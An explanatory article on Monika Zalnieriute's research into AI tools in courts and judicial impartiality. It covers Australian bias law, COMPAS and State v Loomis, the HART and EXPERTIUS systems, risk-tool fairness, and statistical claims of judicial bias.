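# Monika Zalnieriute on AI in Courts and Judicial Impartiality

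## Zalnieriute's work on courts, and the law and tools it concerns

Monika Zalnieriute (Žalnieriūtė in Lithuanian) is a legal scholar who studies how the use of software in judicial decisions affects judges' independence and impartiality. The software may only set out the issues a judge has to settle, or it may score a defendant's risk of reoffending or draft part of the judgment. She began writing on the subject in 2021, before chatbots reached the courts, and has done much of this work with co-authors.

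She started this work at UNSW Sydney, where she became a research fellow in 2018 and a senior lecturer in 2020. There she led a joint project on AI and the courts with the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration, a research and education body for judges. In June 2021 she joined the Law Institute of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences, at first as a non-resident fellow, and Vilnius University's profile of her now lists her as a research professor in its law faculty. From June 2023 to May 2025 she led a Lithuanian project, *AI in Courts*, which aimed to identify the legal risks of AI tools and write guidelines for Lithuanian courts. Lithuania's Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court were partners in the project. Since April 2025 she has held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, an EU grant for individual researchers, at Vrije Universiteit Brussel to study judicial values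 in the age of AI. The fellowship runs to March 2027. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it compares the EU, the UK and the US and draws on interviews with judges, lawyers and policy-makers.

An article on automated government decisions, *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making* (2019), with Lyria Bennett Moses and George Williams, came before the work on courts. The main works on courts are:

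- May 2021: *Technology and the Judicial Role*, a chapter with Felicity Bell in a book on Australian judges, about what new technology does to judicial values and to judges' own sense of their role.
- June 2021: *Technology and the Courts*, a short submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission that applies the chapter's ideas to the law on judicial bias.
- August 2021: a submission to the New South Wales Law Reform Commission on open justice and AI in courts and tribunals.
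- June 2022, with a new edition in December 2023: *AI Decision-Making and the Courts*, a guide to AI for the people who sit in courts and tribunals or run them, by Bell, Bennett Moses, Michael Legg, Jacob Silove and Zalnieriute.
- 2026: *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making*, an article with Tatiana Dancy on what judges must disclose when they rely on AI predictions of behaviour.
- April 2026: *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Technologies in Courts*, which she edited with Agnė Limantė. It has 45 chapters by 72 authors from 25 countries, according to the Law Institute's announcement of the book (2026).

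### Judicial values and the law of bias

In their 2021 chapter, Zalnieriute and Bell ask whether technology supports or undermines each of five values: transparency and accountability (counted as one), independence, impartiality, diversity, and efficiency. The answer for a single tool can differ between values. Software that clears a backlog improves efficiency, but it may do little for independence if a ministry chose it and set its targets. The later guide for judges uses an overlapping list, which omits independence and diversity as headings and adds procedural fairness and access to justice.

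Judicial independence has two parts. Decisional independence is a judge's freedom to decide without outside direction, and institutional independence is the courts' freedom from control by other bodies. Software can affect either. Zalnieriute writes that directing a judge how to decide is arguably impermissible, which concerns decisional independence. Dame Victoria Sharp, then president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court of England and Wales, raised a concern about institutional independence in a June 2026 lecture, *Without Fear or Favour*. Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that Sharp warned that if officials design, buy and assess court tools mainly as ways to improve efficiency, managerial goals may come to override the constitutional function of judges.

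Impartiality means deciding a case without having prejudged it and without favouring a party. It helps to distinguish this from independence, because a judge under no pressure can still favour a friend, and one under heavy government pressure can still approach a particular dispute with an open mind. Some writers treat impartiality as part of independence. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, starts from the assumption that judges must be both impartial and free from pressure by the media, litigants "or even other judges".

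Australian law enforces impartiality through the rule against bias, which covers actual and apprehended bias. Actual bias is essentially prejudgment of the case, and is hard to prove because it depends on what the judge was thinking. Apprehended bias concerns appearances, and disqualifies a judge if a fair-minded lay observer might reasonably think the judge might not bring an impartial mind to the case. The High Court of Australia set out that test in *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000). The double "might" is deliberate, so the objecting party needs to show only a real possibility of bias, not that bias is likely.

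*Ebner* also requires a party making the allegation to take two steps. The party must identify what might lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits, and then explain the logical connection between that thing and the feared departure from the merits. The trial judge in *Ebner* had an interest, through a family trust, in shares in a bank with a stake in the litigation, which satisfied the first step. The objection failed at the second because there was no realistic possibility that the outcome would affect the value of the shares.

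At the first step, parties usually point to facts about the judge, such as a financial interest, a friendship or an earlier remark. A computer-generated score fits less easily, because the judge normally has no stake in the software and has formed no view of the defendant before reading its output. A party who objects to the score therefore has to show how it would lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits. The *Ebner* formula does not rule out this argument, but the High Court did not have software in mind when it wrote the formula.

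### The 2021 inquiry

The Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the federal government on changes to the law, began a review of judicial bias in September 2020 at the request of the Attorney-General, Christian Porter. The background to the review was *Charisteas v Charisteas*, a property dispute between former spouses. While the case was still before him, the trial judge had met the wife's barrister for drinks or coffee, spoken to her by telephone and exchanged text messages with her, without the husband's side knowing. A divided appeal court let the judge's orders stand in July 2020, but in October 2021 the High Court found apprehended bias and sent the dispute back for a new hearing.

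The Commission published its consultation paper, *Judicial Impartiality*, in April 2021, while the High Court appeal was still pending. The paper described the inquiry as Australia's first comprehensive review of the subject and limited it to the federal courts. The Attorney-General had asked the Commission whether the law on actual and apprehended bias was still sufficient to maintain public confidence, whether it was clear enough about conflicts of interest, and whether the procedures for alleging bias worked. Those procedures were contentious because a judge accused of bias ordinarily rules on the accusation. The Commission said it had not found widespread problems with impartiality, but it thought the law needed more certainty and some adjustment to reflect scientific evidence about how far judges can resist bias.

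The paper listed twelve problems, including unclear rules on private contact between judges and lawyers. None concerned software that judges use to decide cases. The closest was the growing public scrutiny of patterns in individual judges' rulings, which the Commission thought the bias rule could not properly address.

Zalnieriute's submission of 4 June 2021 tried to fill this gap by urging the Commission to take account of technology in any reform of the law. She saw benefits in some technology. Electronic systems that assign cases at random, for example, stop anyone from picking a convenient judge. She also raised the question of judges who are Facebook friends with lawyers or parties, which is the same problem as in *Charisteas* but on social media. Her main concern is the use of technology in the decision itself, rather than in filing and communication.

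### The scale of automation

Zalnieriute describes that move by placing systems along a scale. Decision support systems, at one end, inform or structure a decision that a person still makes. They can prompt a judge to consider every relevant factor and leave out irrelevant ones. Human-in-the-loop systems, further along, are more automated but still require a person to act or approve at some point. Systems at the far end involve no human, and the submission names no court that has reached that end.

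The scale measures how much of the work a person still does, not how the software works. Zalnieriute notes that both decision support and human-in-the-loop systems may use different techniques or a mixture of them. Her two examples from outside the United States show why the boundary between these two categories is also unclear.

The first is EXPERTIUS, which her submission describes as a system "used in Mexico" to advise judges and clerks on whether a plaintiff is eligible for a pension. The pension here is maintenance that one family member owes another, not a retirement pension. The system's designer, Cáceres Nieto, describes it in *La inteligencia artificial aplicada al Derecho como una nueva rama* (2023) as a prototype that his university, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, built with the superior court of the state of Tabasco. His team studied 433 court files and interviewed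 experienced judges to learn how they handled the recurring problems of maintenance cases. The aim was to pass that knowledge to novices.

EXPERTIUS has three parts. A tutorial module takes the user through the stages of the case and offers solutions to common difficulties, such as a claimant who cannot sign the claim because she cannot write. An inference module compares the evidence on each disputed point. If a woman says that the defendant is her husband and he denies it, the user gives a weight to each side's evidence and the system works out which claim prevails. The points come in sequence, so if she loses on the marriage, the others need not be considered. The third module suggests an amount, based on the claimant's needs and the defendant's means.

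EXPERTIUS is a fairly pure form of decision support, since its result depends on weights supplied by the human user. It is unclear whether any court uses it today. Its designer still called it a prototype in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the submission's description of a working tool.

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was a tool for police officers, so it bears on judges only by analogy. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced it in 2016 to forecast whether people under arrest would reoffend within two years. The model drew on about 104,000 past custody records and used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from different samples of the data and combines their votes. It classified each person as high, moderate or low risk.

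Formally, a custody officer made the decision and HART advised. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that Geoffrey Barnes, who oversaw the study of the pilot, wrote that the forecasts should never replace human judgment. But the score also controlled access to Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let people avoid prosecution if they completed it. According to the campaign group Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, the programme was open to people with a moderate score but not to those with a high one. Between 2016 and 2021 the force assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once, and 3,292 of the assessments came out high. If officers applied the eligibility rule as written, the score determined who could enter Checkpoint. How often they departed from the rule is unknown,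 because the force has not released figures on how many people it diverted or charged after an assessment.

In the pilot, HART put people in the right category 53.8 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than custody officers, who did so 52.2 per cent of the time. This small lead is more informative than Fair Trials' comparison of HART's accuracy to flipping a coin. That comparison is not quite fair, because there were three categories and a random guess would be right about a third of the time.

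The June 2021 submission described HART in the present tense. Thompson says Durham had stopped using it in September 2020, while Fair Trials says it stopped in 2021.

### Expert systems, machine learning and generative models

EXPERTIUS and HART also differ in how they reach an answer. EXPERTIUS is an expert system, which follows rules that people wrote in advance to imitate a human specialist. Someone who doubts its advice can trace it to a rule or to a weight that the user entered. HART relied on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, so nobody writes the rule that links a given history to a high score. Cáceres Nieto draws the same contrast between EXPERTIUS and systems that use neural networks, whose internal steps people cannot follow. He considers this opacity a serious problem in law, where a decision needs reasons. In his second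 version of EXPERTIUS, he tries to combine pattern-finding with a process that people can inspect.

Zalnieriute describes machine learning as generally able to keep learning from new information. Many systems do so only when people retrain them. Durham gave up one such tool, HART, because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model under proper legal and ethical oversight.

The generative models that courts now face came well after the chapter and the submission. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the judiciary of England and Wales published the UK's first guidelines on judicial use of AI in December 2023. Harkens and Morison (2025) begin their account from that date in *Generative AI and Courts in the UK*, a chapter of the Cambridge handbook. A large language model is a form of machine learning, but its output is open-ended. It is trained on a vast body of text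 and generates its answer piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time. HART could return only three answers, and researchers could check them against two years of arrests, but no later event shows in the same way whether a draft judgment was right.

A generative model also has no fixed place on the scale of automation. A court can use one to transcribe a hearing, summarise the evidence or write the reasons, with each use leaving the judge less of the work than the one before. The Law Institute reports that courts in many countries use AI mainly for technical tasks, such as transcription and removing names from judgments, and are starting to try it for analysing case materials and helping to draft decisions. According to the Legal Futures article *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*, Sharp said in the June 2026 lecture that large language models "do not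 reason as lawyers or judges reason", and that a judge who treats them as a source of judicial reasoning "risks outsourcing part of the judicial function".

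## Whether a judge may rely on a tool the judge cannot examine

Some American courts were already using software whose workings were secret when Zalnieriute wrote to the Australian Law Reform Commission in June 2021. Her main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk-assessment tools that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges, lawyers and corrections departments across the United States use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and supervision. In 2011, the Conference of Chief Justices, which brings together the heads of the state courts, endorsed using such tools in sentencing.

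### The argument from secrecy

Zalnieriute begins by arguing that the companies supplying these tools develop them for profit and do not answer to the public as judges do. A company can protect its software as a trade secret, so outsiders, including the judge, see the score but cannot verify how it was calculated. A judge who relies on the score anyway lets the company's choices shape the decision, even though the parties cannot question the company and an appeal court cannot review those choices.

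Someone has to decide which facts about a defendant count, how much weight each one gets, and how high a score must be before the label changes from medium to high. If a ministry secretly gave judges instructions on these points, most lawyers would call it an attack on judicial independence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* supports extending this concern to companies, because it adopts the view that judges must be independent of commercial interests as well as government.

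Zalnieriute says that secrecy also harms impartiality. The link is less direct, because a company that sells a tool normally does not care whether a particular defendant goes to prison. The stronger point is that secrecy makes bias hard to prove under the *Ebner* test. A defendant who suspects that a score rests on an irrelevant fact needs to know how the tool calculated it, and only the company knows that.

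She also compares the score with expert evidence. A court would not accept an expert who offered no qualifications, no explanation of method or reasoning, and no assurance that the evidence was reliable. Zalnieriute thinks it should hold software to the same standard. She proposes that any software assisting judges be open source, so anyone may inspect the code.

Courts have admitted evidence from secret software. In *Commonwealth v Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania murder case, the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a proprietary program that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people. The defendant objected that no outside scientist could check the method without the source code. The appeal court disagreed, because scientists can test whether a program is reliable without seeing its code. For example, they can run it on samples whose contributors they already know.

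*Foley* weakens the comparison with expert evidence but does not defeat it. The prosecution in that case called an expert witness, Mark Perlin, and the defence could cross-examine him about the program. A judge usually receives a COMPAS score in a written report, with nobody from the company present to answer questions.

### State v Loomis

The leading case on COMPAS began in 2013, when Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials gave the judge a background report that included Loomis's COMPAS results. These rated him high risk on all three scales, which covered pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge cited the results and sentenced him to six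 years in prison followed by five years of community supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He said that trade secrecy stopped him from testing the accuracy of the scores, that a score drawn from data about other people denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool wrongly used his sex as a factor.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the majority, held that Loomis had no right to see the tool's internal workings, because outside studies had checked its accuracy and he could see his own questionnaire answers and the resulting scores. She accepted that a sentence based on the score alone might violate due process, but found that the trial judge had other reasons for this one. She also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average,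 so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both.

The court attached conditions to the future use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report that contains the scores must carry a written warning that:

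- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates risk;
- the scores come from data about groups, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular checking as populations change;
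- its developers designed it for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Two other justices agreed with the result but wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack said that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not rely on them. This distinction seems hard to apply, since giving a score any weight means relying on it to that extent. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's "lack of understanding" of COMPAS a "significant problem". The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked, yet the court had refused the developer's request to file a brief. She wanted sentencing judges to put on record how they had considered the tool, including its strengths and limits. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

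### Taking a score at face value

Zalnieriute writes that judges must take COMPAS projections "on face value" and cannot question the tool's methods. She is right about the methods, since nobody in *Loomis* outside the company knew how COMPAS weighed its inputs, and the court did not insist on finding out. But she goes too far in saying that judges must accept the result. The majority expected judges to use their discretion and disregard a score that did not fit the other evidence. Her own submission acknowledges that a judge must still consider a defendant's arguments about why other factors affect the risk.

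A weaker version of the claim still holds. Suppose a defendant has a high score, and the judge hears that he has good prospects of steady work. The company's public materials show that COMPAS includes questions about education and employment, but not how much weight the answers carry. The judge cannot tell how far the score already reflects his job prospects, so has no good way to decide how much to adjust it.

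The same problem affects the requirement of independent reasons. The trial judge in *Loomis* cited the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's criminal history and his record on supervision, as well as the scores. COMPAS also draws on criminal records, so a judge who sees a long record and then a high score may take the score as confirmation when it partly repeats the record. *Loomis* allows judges to reject a score but gives little guidance on when they should.

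How much judges defer to scores in practice is a separate, empirical question. Zalnieriute cites cases in which judges overturned plea deals and imposed longer sentences because of very high COMPAS scores. These cases show that a score can change a sentence, but not how often this happens. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal risk assessment, covers the performance of the tools, the biases of human judges, and how judges use decision aids. How much an accurate score helps, or an inaccurate one harms, may depend on whether judges follow it.

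### Open justice and open-source software

Zalnieriute took the argument to a second inquiry in August 2021. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission was reviewing the law on open justice, the principle that courts should work in public view. Its draft proposals dealt with technology mainly as a way to access the courts. In *Open Justice and Technology*, Zalnieriute (2021) asked the commission to look beyond social media and remote hearings and consider the software that courts and tribunals use in making decisions. She repeated her call for open-source software, but this time she added that many challenges would remain even with it.

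Zalnieriute draws her reasons from the researcher Jenna Burrell, who identified three sources of opacity in software. The first is deliberate secrecy, as with COMPAS, and the second is that most people cannot read code. The third is machine learning. The software does not reason as people do, so even a trained reader may be unable to work out how the code and data together produced a result. Publishing the code deals only with secrecy. Zalnieriute points out that COMPAS's code would not contain reasons for the tool's conclusions, and few people could understand the code anyway. She expects transparency to decline as systems become more complex.

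Judges have to give reasons for their decisions. Zalnieriute cites *Wainohu v New South Wales* (2011), in which the High Court of Australia struck down a law that allowed judges to make declarations about criminal organisations without giving reasons. If part of a judge's reasoning is a score that nobody can explain, the written reasons are incomplete. Open-source software would help by letting outside specialists look for errors, but it would not by itself supply the missing explanation.

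The European project FAIR-PReSONS is building a tool along the lines she proposed. The project's *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction* describes it as an open-source system, meant mainly for judges, that uses data from offender management systems in Greece, Portugal and Bulgaria. It combines a neural network with a knowledge graph, a readable map of the relations between people, court decisions and sentences. The judge can see how the system weighs different variables, and the judge makes the decision.

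The developers say this combination overcomes the difficulty of explaining neural networks. That is a strong claim, since a readable map of the inputs does not necessarily show what the network did with them. Privacy also limits the project's openness. The developers use artificial records for Portugal and anonymised ones for Greece and Bulgaria wherever possible, so an outside expert could read all the code and still be unable to examine the original records of the people whose cases the system learned from.

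### A stricter standard for predictions of behaviour

In their 2026 article, Dancy and Zalnieriute turn from the design of the software to the duties of the judge who uses it. They draw on case law, real examples and semi-structured interviews with judges and lawyers, a method in which the interviewer prepares questions but is free to follow up on the answers. They ask four questions:

- why transparency matters in judicial decisions;
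- what information judges must communicate to achieve it;
- whether judges can get that information;
- what to do if they cannot.

They argue that judges who rely on AI predictions of how people will behave should have to meet a stringent transparency threshold. The second and third questions are the difficult ones for COMPAS. A judge can always disclose that they used a tool, what they used it for and how much weight they gave it. Abrahamson's proposal in *Loomis* was largely about this kind of disclosure. But the judge depends on the company for the information needed to explain how the tool arrived at its score.

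Courts have good reason to ask for more from software that predicts behaviour than from software that matches DNA. A DNA program reports on a physical fact, and if tests show that it is more accurate than people, a court may not need to know how it works. A risk score can lead a court to burden a person more heavily for something that has not happened, and the score may depend on matters outside the person's control. The fuller COMPAS assessment, for example, covers whether a defendant's parents separated and whether family members committed crimes. Even if those facts help to predict reoffending, it seems unfair to keep people in prison because of them. A judge who knows only the tool's accuracy rate cannot tell whether such facts affected a defendant's score.

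Dancy and Zalnieriute's fourth question is what should happen when the information is missing. *Loomis* requires a warning that nobody will explain the weights, but the judge still does not learn them. A threshold in the ordinary sense would be stricter, because the judge would have to disregard the prediction until the information became available. Courts might not need the source code. If the company allowed it, an independent tester could change one fact at a time, such as the defendant's employment, and record how the score changed. For a simple tool, this might reveal most of what a judge needs to know.

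Interviews are useful for part of this inquiry because judgments rarely record how a judge understood a score, and an interviewer can ask. Interviews can also reveal practical problems. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, an American interview study, all three participating judges thought algorithms could be helpful but wanted to know how they worked. One said that defence lawyers often face logistical and financial obstacles to scrutinising algorithms, and publishing code would not remove them.

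Interviews with three judges, or even with the 20 German judges in *Cui bono?*, an exploratory study of what judges expect from AI, cannot show how common such views are across a judiciary. Interviewees may also misjudge how much a score influences them. How transparent judges ought to be is a question of principle, so the case for a stringent threshold depends more on Dancy and Zalnieriute's reasons than on how many of their interviewees would support it.

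### Hidden human reasoning and justification

One objection is that judges' own reasoning is also partly hidden, because their written reasons may leave out what really influenced the decision. Zalnieriute concedes some of this in the New South Wales submission. She cites the legal technology writer Richard Susskind for the idea that a well-designed system could reveal every step of a decision, and she accepts that a human judge cannot.

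The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that the fair comparison is between computers and sentencing as it exists now, not an ideal that no court has achieved. In reply, the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* accepts that a modest improvement can be worth having, but points out that people need some idea of good sentencing to recognise an improvement. Chiao's comparison is also hard to use in defence of COMPAS, because in *Loomis* the software did not replace the judge's hidden reasoning but added a second hidden process to it. That second process is harder to challenge on appeal because the company states no reasons.

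Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, question whether people need to see inside an algorithm. Transparency is supposed to make procedures fair, make AI trustworthy, and help people contest decisions or plan around them. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that what they call justifiability serves these goals better. An algorithm is justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct, even if they don't know how it reached that decision.

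Babic, Cohen and Savulescu defend a similar view in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). They distinguish motivating reasons, which led someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. They argue that an algorithm cannot provide the motivating reasons that a proper explanation needs. In their view, it can still provide a justification, because that requires only normative reasons. They also note that simple, understandable models are hard to build for text and images. A court that insisted on such models would therefore struggle to use AI for much legal work.

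Their approach suits legal argument well. In *At the boundary*, Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) quote US Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan, who told a judicial conference that the AI model Claude had done "an exceptional job" on an extremely difficult Confrontation Clause question. The clause gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. A judge can check an argument about it against the constitutional text and earlier cases without knowing how the model works. A bare risk score like the one COMPAS produces contains no argument to check, so justifiability is a much better defence of AI legal analysis than of COMPAS.

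Good reasons for a decision are an incomplete defence to a claim of bias, because courts consider what might have influenced the judge as well as whether the result was right. In *Charisteas*, the High Court did not have to find that the judge's orders were wrong, and good reasons for them would not have excused his private contact with a barrister. A defendant could likewise object that a risk score had introduced an improper consideration, even if someone could later give good reasons for the same sentence.

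### Dependence on suppliers

Legal Futures reports that Sharp, in her June 2026 lecture, also warned of "system capture", in which courts come to depend on a few proprietary systems that are "updated invisibly and controlled externally". This problem would remain even if every AI output came with a sound justification. She feared a gradual drift rather than a sudden takeover, with courts adopting standard prompts and summaries, then standard risk scores, and eventually standard outcomes. She said that people tend to defer to systems that seem technical and neutral, and that judges need to be free from hidden dependencies that shape the answer before they have finished reasoning.

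A judge could confirm that everything in an AI summary was correct and still not notice that the system regularly left out a certain kind of argument. If every court used the same system, there might be no other summary to compare it with. Sharp was describing a risk, not a court that had already lost control, so her warning does not show how likely this is. But it does suggest a better case for Zalnieriute's open-source remedy than the hope that published code will explain a decision.

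A court that ran an open model on its own computers could keep the same version for as long as it liked and test it on old cases. The judges might not understand its answers any better, but the supplier could no longer change the system without their knowledge. The court would need money and staff to maintain it, the kind of burden that led Durham Constabulary to give up HART.

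## Whether algorithms reduce bias in judging or add to it

Zalnieriute treats only some court software as a threat to impartiality. Her June 2021 submission welcomes random electronic allocation, which stops anyone from picking the judge, and electronic case management, which leaves a record that can reveal irregularities, such as a case moved to another judge for no stated reason. These tools affect how a case reaches the judge, not what the judge decides.

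### Discriminatory records

Zalnieriute argues that tools that help judges with the decision itself may repeat past discrimination if they learn from records of it, and that judges who use these tools will then repeat it too. Suppose the police stop people more often in one district than in another where just as many people break the law. They will make more arrests in the first district, so a tool that learns from arrests will rate its residents as more dangerous. A judge who follows the tool will detain more of them, even if the judge has no prejudice against them and knows nothing about the policing.

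Leaving race out of the tool does not prevent racial bias, because other facts can stand in for race. *Man and Machine*, the 2026 review of research on criminal risk assessment, gives postcode and age as examples. Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a tool that counts youth as a risk will tend to give Black defendants higher scores.

Risk-assessment tools that do not use machine learning also draw on past cases, so they can carry over the same discrimination. Most tools in use are of this kind and rely on older statistical methods. Zalnieriute describes COMPAS as a machine-learning tool, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum.

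Testing may not reveal the bias. Researchers usually check a tool's predictions against later arrests or convictions. If policing is uneven, the test data have the same fault as the original records, and a biased tool can look accurate. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that use outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol.

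### The case for correcting judges with software

Supporters of these tools point to the faults of human judges. Zalnieriute cites, for example, the Australian scholars Nigel Stobbs, Dan Hunter and Mirko Bagaric, who claimed in a 2017 article on AI in sentencing that properly designed and tested systems can control for human bias or remove it.

There is plenty of evidence of those faults. *Man and Machine* lists experiments in which judges let an irrelevant number influence a sentence or an award of damages, or treated people from other social groups less favourably. Studies of real cases have found similar patterns. Asylum judges have differed enormously in their rulings even when cases were randomly assigned. Judges may also consider less of the evidence than they think. In one experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of participants.

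A conventional risk-assessment tool gives the same score for the same facts. Its developers can test it on thousands of past cases, and a correction improves the advice in every court that uses the tool. Judges are much harder to test or correct in this way.

The most impressive result in the review comes from a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Such studies are difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But cases were randomly assigned to judges who differed in leniency, so Kleinberg's team could use the defendants whom lenient judges had released to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released similar people.

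In their simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of minor offences.

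Zalnieriute replies that most such systems are for administrative decisions, not judicial ones, which require discretion. Her point has less force for the bail decisions in Kleinberg's study, because the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. It has more force in sentencing, where a judge also has to decide what punishment the crime deserves, which an accurate forecast cannot settle.

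Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, rejects the idea that human and artificial bias are equally problematic. Errors in an opaque system may be hard to detect, and the system can magnify them. Lopes also draws on psychological research which found that people accept a decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair, even when they lose. So even a more accurate tool could damage trust if defendants felt that nobody had listened to them. Although a widely used tool can magnify errors, as Lopes warns, it can also spread an improvement.

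### How accurate and fair the tools are

Kleinberg's team built its own algorithm for the study, but the tools that courts use are less impressive. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *Man and Machine* reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 in studies of six pretrial tools, and of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. Even at the top of these ranges, a tool would rank about one in four such pairs in the wrong order.

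Whether a tool is fair depends partly on the definition of fairness. One analysis of 11 studies found that pretrial tools generally predicted outcomes about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies found that they predicted less well for defendants of colour. The researchers mostly checked whether people predicted to reoffend did so equally often in each group. A tool can pass this check and still make more mistakes at the expense of one group.

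Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group as high risk, and 30 of them reoffend. It labels 20 people in the second group as high risk, and 12 of them reoffend. The high-risk label is correct 60 per cent of the time in both groups. But the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40 per cent), compared with 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent).

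When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can equalise both the reliability of the label and the error rates across groups, except in unusual circumstances. Which kind of equality matters more is a moral and legal choice that the court would still face with better data.

### What judges do with the scores

The second step of Zalnieriute's argument, that judges will repeat a tool's bias, is an empirical claim about how judges respond to scores. The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial of a risk-assessment tool in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the results of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, in only some of the cases. When they received its recommendation, they followed it about 70 per cent of the time. But they treated safe defendants as risky, and risky ones as safe, about as often with the tool as without it. This held across race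 and gender.

A judge who follows a recommendation might have made the same decision without it, so the 70 per cent figure overstates the tool's influence. If scores rarely change judges' decisions, a biased tool will do less harm than Zalnieriute fears, and an accurate one will do less good than its supporters hope. However, this was one trial of one tool, and nearly all the research in the review comes from the United States.

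Judges can also introduce bias when they reject a tool's advice. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, when judges departed from the advice, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. A study of 62 judges found that some improved on the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by making good use of facts it lacked. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Keeping a human in charge therefore does not reliably remove bias.

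### Statistics as proof of bias

Judicial analytics uses statistics or machine learning to find patterns in judges' past decisions or to predict rulings from them. A party who learns that a judge almost never rules for people in their position might want to use that record to have the judge disqualified. Australian courts have so far refused to accept such figures as proof of bias.

In *Vietnam Veterans' Association v Gallagher* (1994), Justice Heerey said that a record of past decisions could suggest only that similar decisions were likely in future, which was not enough to show bias. The distinction makes sense because someone may repeatedly reach the same result for good reasons, such as when the cases all raise the same bad legal argument.

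*ALA15 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2016) tested this reasoning with more extreme figures. According to the evidence described in *A Data Driven Approach to Evaluating and Improving Judicial Decision-Making* (Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and Walsh, 2022), Judge Street had decided 254 migration cases over six months and ruled for the applicant in two (0.79 per cent), neither of them contested. Tribunals' annual reports gave average success rates of 10.8 and 12.2 per cent for comparable applications. At those rates, about 27 to 31 of the 254 applicants would have succeeded.

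The Full Court of the Federal Court rejected the claim of apprehended bias. It found the comparison flawed because the averages came from an earlier period and included the results of later appeals. It also held that a fair-minded observer would normally need an analysis of the judge's individual decisions to put the numbers in context. Even if some or all of the decisions were wrong, the observer would allow for "human frailty". Under the *Ebner* test, the applicant had identified a pattern but had not shown a logical connection between it and the judge deciding a case other than on its merits.

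In *BDS17 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), the Federal Court again rejected statistical evidence. Zalnieriute cites the case for the view that such evidence lacks probative value, meaning it does little to prove the point.

The legal scholar Matthew Groves thinks the court in *ALA15* went too far, because some figures are so one-sided that they may mean something even without a detailed analysis. His criticism is persuasive on the second part of the reasoning, because the test for apprehended bias requires only a real possibility of bias, and an observer who has to study 254 judgments before forming a view is hardly a lay observer. But the court was right to be wary of the comparison, because a low success rate may reflect the cases rather than the judge.

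### Why the mix of cases matters

Two hypothetical judges treat cases identically. Weak cases succeed 10 per cent of the time before either judge, and strong cases 40 per cent. Judge A hears mostly weak cases and Judge B mostly strong ones.

| | Weak cases allowed | Strong cases allowed | All cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 18 of 180 | 8 of 20 | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| Judge B | 6 of 60 | 56 of 140 | 62 of 200 (31%) |

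The same applicant would have the same chance of success before either judge. The gap that makes success seem more than twice as likely before Judge B is therefore not evidence of bias.

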